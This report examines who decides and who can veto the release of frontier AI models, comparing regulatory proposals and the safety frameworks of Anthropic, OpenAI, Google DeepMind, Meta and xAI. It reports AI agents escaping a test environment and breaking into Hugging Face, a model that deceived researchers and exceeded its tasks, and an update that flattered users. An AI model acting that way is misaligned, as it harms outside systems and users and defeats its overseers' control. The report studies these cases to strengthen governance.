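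New models also arrive quickly. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, found that his review of Argon's safety documents was already largely out of date. Most gaps between launches are probably longer, but a ten-month review like the FDA's could still finish after the developer had replaced the model. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, told Amodei that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues, Fortune (2026) reports. (The DMV is the US driving licence office, notorious for its waiting rooms.)

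Mark and Scher (2025) support approval rules but share part of this worry in *Governing AI R&D*. They think such rules would probably survive a constitutional challenge but that an agency's procedures may be too slow for AI. Tight deadlines may not solve this, since some disputed evidence suggests that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

Under a faster test modeled on the 510(k) route for medical devices, a developer would show that its new model is substantially equivalent to one already in use. This could work for minor releases, but it fits frontier models badly because the most important launches are of models that can do something their predecessors couldn't. Even minor releases could add up to a large untested change, as happened with the ASR hip implant.

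### What three proposals from 2024 got right

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the need for approval gives drug companies a strong motive to obey the law, while rich technology companies can treat fines as a budget item. This is the strongest reason to copy the FDA. It applies even where the science is weak, because a developer that needs a regulator's approval also has a reason to pay for better tests. The incentive is stronger if the company will soon need approval for its next product, as AI developers would.

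In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) designed a full approval process. Under it, Northmoor would need a Training Authorization before training Tarn with more than a set amount of computing power. To get one, it would have to describe the model, the training timetable, its security measures and the abilities it expected Tarn to develop.

While Tarn was being trained under monitoring, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, called the Certification Basis, and Northmoor would plan experiments to show that Tarn met each one. After training, Northmoor would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If Tarn passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating how Northmoor could use Tarn and which safety measures Northmoor had to maintain.

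Salvador's process handles the speed problem better than the FDA's because the regulator does much of its work during training. It would also prevent Northmoor's engineers from using Tarn in March without approval, although Salvador admits that secret internal use would be hard to catch. He expected that it would be hard to write a complete list of requirements and to design reliable experiments for them. METR's October review suggests that both problems remain unsolved for misalignment.

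Carpenter and Ezell were more sceptical. The two main obstacles they saw were enforcing the rules and measuring catastrophic risk without the large samples and well-defined harms of drug trials. But they did not think approval regulation was impossible. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block new ones. The government gained that power decades later, as the science of testing improved. Regulators could learn from lighter rules for AI in the same way. They acknowledged, however, that with this approach the first clear lesson might be a catastrophe.

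Events in 2025 and 2026 have changed some of the assumptions behind these proposals. When Salvador wrote, US developers could train any model however they liked, and all testing before launch was voluntary. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, and the federal government has shown that it can delay a release. Carpenter and Ezell worried about harms that nobody had yet imagined. Regulators now have real incidents to study, though none has been catastrophic. Carpenter and Ezell also expected developers to resist sharing information. METR's access is a partial exception, but it depends on Anthropic's consent.

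The assumption that the danger begins when a product reaches the market probably now fits AI models least well. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own internal use than through outside use. If so, AI Now's checkpoint at market entry comes too late for that risk, and Salvador's earlier checkpoint fits better. Market entry is still a sensible checkpoint for misuse by customers.

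### Copying aviation instead

Salvador based his design on the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of new aircraft types, and Amodei also names the FAA as his model. Amodei wants a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in his four areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. These rules would bind the company Amodei runs, which could afford to comply more easily than a small rival. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI and Google also cite older regulators as models, but that the three companies' leaders disagree about whether the government alone should make the final decision.

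Aviation regulation fits AI models in some ways. The FAA settles the requirements for a new design with its maker before the decisive tests, which suits a technology where each generation brings new dangers. A crash can also kill people on the ground, just as a model can harm people who don't use it. But engineers can predict much more of an aircraft's behaviour from physics than they can of a model's from theory, and a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave more safely during tests than in use. Copying the FAA's process wouldn't supply the missing tests for misalignment.

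Salvador supported his case by noting that US commercial aviation had just two deaths from 2010 until he wrote in 2024. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. That accident involved traffic in crowded airspace, so it isn't strong evidence against aircraft certification. But it is a reminder that the earlier safety record also depended on pilots, air traffic controllers and crash investigators, and AI has few equivalents of these.

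The Boeing 737 MAX is a more direct warning. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about a flight control system that contributed to both crashes. Amodei's third-party testers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but like the FAA, they would rely on the developer to tell them what had changed.

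Amodei thinks that future models may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules. Mark and Scher already list the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission among their regulatory models, because a company needs its permission both to build a reactor and to operate it. Under a similar system, Northmoor would need one permit to train Tarn and another to deploy it, much as Salvador proposed.

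## Who makes the release decision inside the leading AI companies?

The US government delayed some releases in 2026, but every release still begins with a decision inside the company that built the model. The rules for that decision are in the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it must do before deploying. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve covered accountability in some way, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. But a company can publish a precise threshold for biological weapons without disclosing who approves a release.

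### Anthropic's two deciders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) probably has the most detailed procedure. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on its website on 2 December.

Anthropic's experts assess the catastrophic risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They approve the report before sending it, with their decision and the internal criticism, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects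 most of the directors.

The officer also approves individual deployment decisions and checks major contracts against the policy. Anthropic appointed co-founder Jared Kaplan to the post in October 2024. If a decision needs both signatures, as the wording suggests, the officer can veto a launch that the chief executive wants. However, the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two, and no specific protection for an officer whom the chief executive wants to replace. By contrast, EU law forbids medical device makers from penalising their compliance officers for doing the job properly.

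Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a model can come out between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis of its risks at release. For a model in internal use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Engineers could therefore use such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about it, although Anthropic considers internal use the more likely route to a catastrophe through misalignment. The next Risk Report must explain how the company made the decision to deploy the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* also describes a review before internal deployment, but the policy doesn't specify the steps.

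Outside reviewers mostly get involved after the decision. Under the formal procedure, they receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move this review earlier. The review is compulsory if the Trust asks for one, or if the report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets this definition.

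The staff are a further check. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, whereas until July all staff with regular clearance received it. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. The board hears about all such complaints every quarter, and promptly if one proves correct and involves a serious safety risk.

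Anthropic's policy is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so breaching the policy would not necessarily be illegal.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust has a direct say over a release only when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. Both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report for such a release.

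That appears to create two vetoes over the most tempting excuse for a risky launch, but the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. The chief executive and the officer would presumably decide, and they could avoid both vetoes by basing their case on something else. The approval also applies to the Risk Report, so it is unclear whether a launch between two reports would have to wait for approval.

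The Trust's other powers concern information. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. But the board can change the policy on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, and only has to consult the Trust, so in principle it could remove the Trust's veto.

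The Trust's greatest power is indirect. Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to go public describes how the company divides its votes. The Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. In almost every other vote, a single share held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1%. The founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

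Under this structure, investors who want faster launches can't outvote the founders or choose most of the directors, and outside shareholders can't stop a launch they think reckless. If the Trust objected to one, it could elect different directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That is a real threat over a year or two, but it would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

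### OpenAI's advisers and its committee with a veto

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

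Under version 2, staff test a model and report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees from across the company. The group judges whether the model has reached the High level, meaning that it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, or the Critical level, meaning that it opens up a new route. If it has reached either level, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether they are good enough. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, so a decision about a model like Astra starts well before launch.

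The framework gives the final decision to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and may decide without it, so the group has only a fairly weak right to be consulted. Its firmest power is over the harm scenarios on which OpenAI bases its thresholds, since METR notes that the group must approve them.

It has also become less clear who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the Financial Times is right, the advisory group has lost its main source of evidence, unless other teams took over the tests.

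In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organisations that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI still decides whether to release the models.

OpenAI's strongest check on release decisions is its Safety and Security Committee. The board formed the committee in May 2024 and included the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, and OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied about safety. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the committee access to the process and lets the board reverse leadership's decisions.

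The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could have opposed this. Her statement that she did not object records several terms:

- The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and not to the company itself.
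- It can require extra safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

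OpenAI's committee has the clearest written veto at any of the five companies. It doesn't have to prove that leadership broke a rule, and OpenAI can't abolish the veto just by editing its framework. The Foundation can also remove the company's directors if they resist.

The committee can use its veto only if it acts in time, and the published terms don't specify how many days' notice leadership must give it before a launch. The members' independence is also limited, since nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the parties agreed to the terms. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two did not. The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance but has no vote on a launch.

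### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI identify fewer people

The procedures of the other three companies are much vaguer. The versions described here date from 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may make the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Version 3.0 also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

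A body inside Google holds launch authority over the most dangerous models, but it is hard to tell which one. The previous version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, gave three examples, joined by "and/or": Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework has no rule on whether Google's chief executive can overrule these councils. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, but has not committed to doing so.

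At Meta, the research and product teams assess the risk that remains after safeguards, joined by reviewers from several disciplines when needed. Under the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, "a leadership team" then asks for more tests, demands more safeguards, or approves the model. Meta does not identify the team's members. The company promises to stop development if it can't reduce the risk of a model that has reached the critical threshold. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board would be in a weak position to overrule him regardless of the framework.

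xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, had promised a finished framework within three months of its draft of February 2025. It missed that deadline and published its Risk Management Framework in August. The document contains some unusually exact numbers. For example, xAI aims for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information about dangerous subjects. But nobody in the document has the job of approving or refusing a launch. xAI only intends to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, and describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", in the passage that METR quotes. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework but none for halting development.

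### When a rival has already released a comparable model

Companies worry that if they hold back a model, a less careful rival will release a similar one and expose the public to the danger anyway. Most of the frameworks have some exception for this.

OpenAI's framework has the most explicit provision for relaxing safeguards in response to a competitor. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The framework has no special procedure for this decision, so it would presumably follow the usual route, in which the advisory group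 recommends and leadership decides. The Safety and Security Committee could still halt OpenAI's release.

The requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits a race to the bottom. If two companies had this rule, neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But a third company without the rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stricter than its own.

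Google DeepMind's exception is looser. The company warns that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Meta built its exception into the thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model did not reach the threshold, without having to invoke or announce an exception.

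Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company could loosen this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

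Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to tell whether either situation applies.

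Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model while a careless rival is two months behind. Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first promise to apply, and the rival's safeguards are too weak for the second. Anthropic could still wait, and its policy states that it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to. If the chief executive and the officer go ahead largely because the rival would soon pose the same risk, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

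Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could well be true, but its old promise applied unless something unusual happened, and its new ones apply only if Anthropic can establish facts about its rivals. Outsiders would most want a promise when companies with uneven safeguards are in a close race.

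### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several restrictions that go beyond the policy. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

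Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, because it found them below the standard that more capable models need. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passages on both measures but treats the six-week training delay as a release delay. The pause on releases has no fixed length.

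Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The wait is an experiment and, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Even so, it is a rare example of a company restricting internal deployment for a set time, regardless of test results.

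Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) summarises modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. In the same modelling, applying the 14-day wait to every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low.

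Outsiders also can't easily check whether the training delay hurt Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, which makes a fake pause seem less likely. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, since the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

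Amodei writes that "we" decided on these measures, and the passages announcing them do not name the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust. He hopes to formalise the measures over time, but the July policy was still in force on 2 December, and it contains neither the pause on releases nor the 14-day wait. Anthropic could therefore end both without needing the board to approve a policy change.

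### The written division of authority

The table sets out what the companies have put in writing, which may differ from who prevails in a dispute.

| Company | Who decides | Who advises | Who holds a veto | Who is told | What the documents leave unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff experts; outside reviewers, mostly after the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only if the case relies heavily on the risks from rivals' models | The board and the Trust, after the decision; staff; the public, with redactions | What happens if the two deciders disagree; who judges how heavily the case relies on rivals |
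| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The Safety Advisory Group; embedded outside assessors | The Safety and Security Committee; the board can also reverse a decision | The Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports | How long before a launch the committee must hear of it |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, for models that reach a critical level | The staff who write the safety case | No separate veto | Governments, as an aim, if a serious risk remains | Which council decides; who can overrule it |
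| Meta | "A leadership team" | Research and product teams; reviewers from several disciplines | No separate veto | Nobody specified | Who belongs to the team; whether the board has any role |
| SpaceX/xAI | Nobody specified | "Risk owners", if xAI appoints them | Nobody specified | Possibly the police, if serious harm is imminent | Who approves a launch, and who could refuse it |

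## Can anyone inside an AI company stop a launch?

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can probably refuse one. Neither power is much use if its holder learns about a launch on the day it happens, or loses the job for objecting. Former employees' accounts, company statements and sworn testimony show how internal checks have worked in practice. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, whose disputes have become public more often than its rivals', so it can't show which company is worst.

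### What an internal veto needs

Suppose the safety committee of Northmoor's board may stop the launch of Tarn. Whether that veto binds depends on five things:

- Access to the evidence: the committee sees the test results themselves, and not only a summary from the team that wants to launch.
- Time: it gets the results early enough to read them, ask for more tests and meet.
- Protection from dismissal: the chief executive can't replace members who refuse.
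- A default of no launch: if the committee hasn't decided, Tarn waits.
- An outside witness: if somebody overrides the committee, a person or body outside Northmoor finds out.

The default probably matters most, because it changes other people's incentives within the company. If Tarn launches unless the committee objects, a manager in a hurry gains by sending the results late, but if Tarn can't launch until the committee approves, the same manager gains by sending them early. The quality control unit in a drug factory has this advantage, since no batch may leave without its approval. The drawback of requiring any approval in advance is that it causes delay.

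### The board that approved GPT-4 after the test

By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful new models before either company deployed them. Requiring approval first was the right default, but late that year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it.

The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. He added that the board did nothing to stop the wider release once it knew. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board approved them later.

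OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just spent hours briefing them without mentioning it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

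Some of this history came up under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a recorded deposition, Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the joint board. She said this was untrue, and that the company's top lawyer had given her a different account. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified that she did not think the test in India had been very dangerous, but that she wanted the company to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Altman defended his honesty on the stand. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle who was right about the joint board.

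Campbell's view of the risk seems fair, since a small search test of GPT-4 was unlikely to cause a disaster. But the episode exposes a weakness in internal vetoes. Blocking launches by default works only if people submit their models for review, and in India one of the two companies that had created the board deployed a model without submitting it. Nobody outside had a right to know, and the story came out only about 18 months later, through a departing employee.

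### The directors who learned about ChatGPT on Twitter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had received no notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. The directors had more legal power than any safety committee because they could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't use that power to stop a launch they didn't know about.

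Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board later, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had begun as a research project. It ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable defence of the safety decision, because the launch gave people little ability that they couldn't already get, but it does less to justify not telling the board. ChatGPT started a race among the largest technology companies, which a board would want to discuss and which OpenAI's managers didn't foresee. If managers report only the launches they consider important, the board depends on their forecasts. A duty to notify the board of every public release would avoid this and take little work.

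### About a week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first major launch after OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date first, and that the safety team had to fit its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team also denied skipping tests, but told the newspaper that this hadn't been the best way to work and that the company was rethinking it.

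The tests rated GPT-4o "medium" risk, and the framework at the time allowed OpenAI to release models with that rating. No catastrophe followed, so there is no clear evidence that the hurry led to a wrong decision. But if the results had been worse on the sixth day, the testers would have had to cancel an event the whole company was preparing for, with almost no time to check their results.

An update to the same model in April 2025 caused a milder problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they could only comment. The company released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later wrote that launching had been the wrong call, and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch even when the usual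 measurements look good.

### What happens to people who object

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them stood to profit from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and two of the other directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

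The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it, so this was not strictly a failed safety veto. But it shows a limit to legal protection. Altman had no power to remove these directors, and they lost their seats anyway because the staff and the main investor wouldn't accept their decision. A safety committee that blocked a very profitable model could face the same pressure.

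Ordinary employees have less protection than directors. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, some time after he sent directors a memo about weak defences against theft of the company's secrets. He says the company cited the memo as a reason. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagrees with many of his claims. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred large developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing serious risks who report a catastrophic danger. The law makes it safer for those staff to give a warning, but it does not require the company to act on it.

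### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The most serious case on record happened before any launch, in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 29 September the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to measure their abilities or to keep them secure. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI took no extra precautions. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the Times article.

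A longer summary of the Times article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had raised similar concerns for months, including about the company's everyday security software. They said OpenAI ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees also said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

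OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some development work.

The Times relied on employees who had no permission to speak publicly, but its reporters saw the emails. Other evidence supports its account. When OpenAI published its technical report on the break-in, Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from tests. Outside researchers later found that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). That was about two months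 before the main attack, and better monitoring might well have detected the activity.

The two employees had evidence and raised it in good time, but they had no power to delay the tests. A stronger veto over releases would not obviously have helped, because the harm came before there was a release to veto. The published terms of the Safety and Security Committee's veto don't require OpenAI to ask the committee before starting a dangerous test. 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, so the gap probably matters at other companies too.

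### Launches that companies delayed or narrowed

Companies have also held models back. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models a few days before.

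This was a costly decision, and OpenAI attributed it to concerns that its researchers had raised. But the circumstances were unusual. The break-in had put the company under intense scrutiny, and it still had a new model to sell because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. The cancellation is good evidence that staff can now persuade OpenAI's leaders, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the leaders disagreed with the staff or if a rival were ahead.

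There are older examples:

| Model | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Published smaller versions first and the full weights nine months later | Possible misuse for fake text |
| Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Kept the first version back for months and released it after ChatGPT | More safety testing, and fear of starting a race |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2022–23) | Waited more than six months after training | Safety work |
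| GPT-4o's voice mode (OpenAI, 2024) | Postponed the first trial by about a month | Better refusal of forbidden content, among other things |
| OpenAI's open-weight models (2025) | Postponed the release, then published in August | More safety tests, because nobody can recall published weights |

Two of these delays look unnecessary in hindsight. GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, and Anthropic's caution in 2022 did not prevent a race, because OpenAI started one. The delay of the open-weight models is easier to defend, because their release could not be undone.

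As far as the public record shows, the company's leaders made or accepted all of these decisions. It is hard to find a case in which a safety officer, committee or board stopped a model that the chief executive still wanted to launch. Such cases may exist, because a committee that quietly rejects a model in March leaves no public record if the company launches a safer version in May. A chief executive who expects a refusal may also never ask. Outsiders hear much more about warnings that failed, because the people who gave them have a reason to talk. Having an outside witness would help because nobody can verify a veto that leaves no record.

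### Internal audit and three lines of defence

One proposed fix is the "three lines of defence", a corporate governance model that many banks use. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends it, and his *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes how an AI company could apply it.

At Northmoor, the first line would be the researchers and product managers who build Tarn and are responsible for its risks every day. The second line would be specialists in risk, security and legal compliance, who set the rules, advise the first line and challenge its judgements. The third line would be internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs. The auditors would report to the board, not the chief executive.

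Schuett develops the last part in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). For instance, internal auditors could discover that Northmoor's testers never get enough time and tell the directors directly. They could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. This would have suited the OpenAI employees who emailed their executives in 2026, since an auditor could have examined the monitoring and reported the findings to the board without asking those executives first.

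Internal auditors improve access to the evidence. They normally have some protection, because under the profession's standards the board should approve the chief auditor's appointment and removal. But they don't have a veto. They examine whether a process works, often months later, and would lose some independence if they approved individual launches. Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough.

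In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards found that the three lines had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. Banks had blurred who was responsible for what, and their risk, compliance and audit staff had too little status to challenge the people making money. AI companies could easily repeat these mistakes, because their best-known researchers and most valuable products are in the first line.

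### A separate board for internal deployment

Stix and colleagues address the period before release, when the Hugging Face break-in happened. They propose that each company create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety framework through technical monitoring and human review.

Before Northmoor's engineers could start using Tarn in March, the company would have to test whether the model schemes, meaning it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Northmoor would also need rules on which employees may use Tarn and for what. The most sensitive uses would be open only to employees who need them, and perhaps only to those with a security clearance. Before internal use begins, Northmoor would also write a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards,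 and share the important parts with cleared staff and government agencies.

Sharing the card would let an outside agency check whether Northmoor did what it had said it would do. An agency that had read in February that Northmoor would monitor every test could ask in May why the company had not. The separate board also makes supervising internal use someone's specific job, which reduces the risk that everyone treats a test as too minor to need approval.

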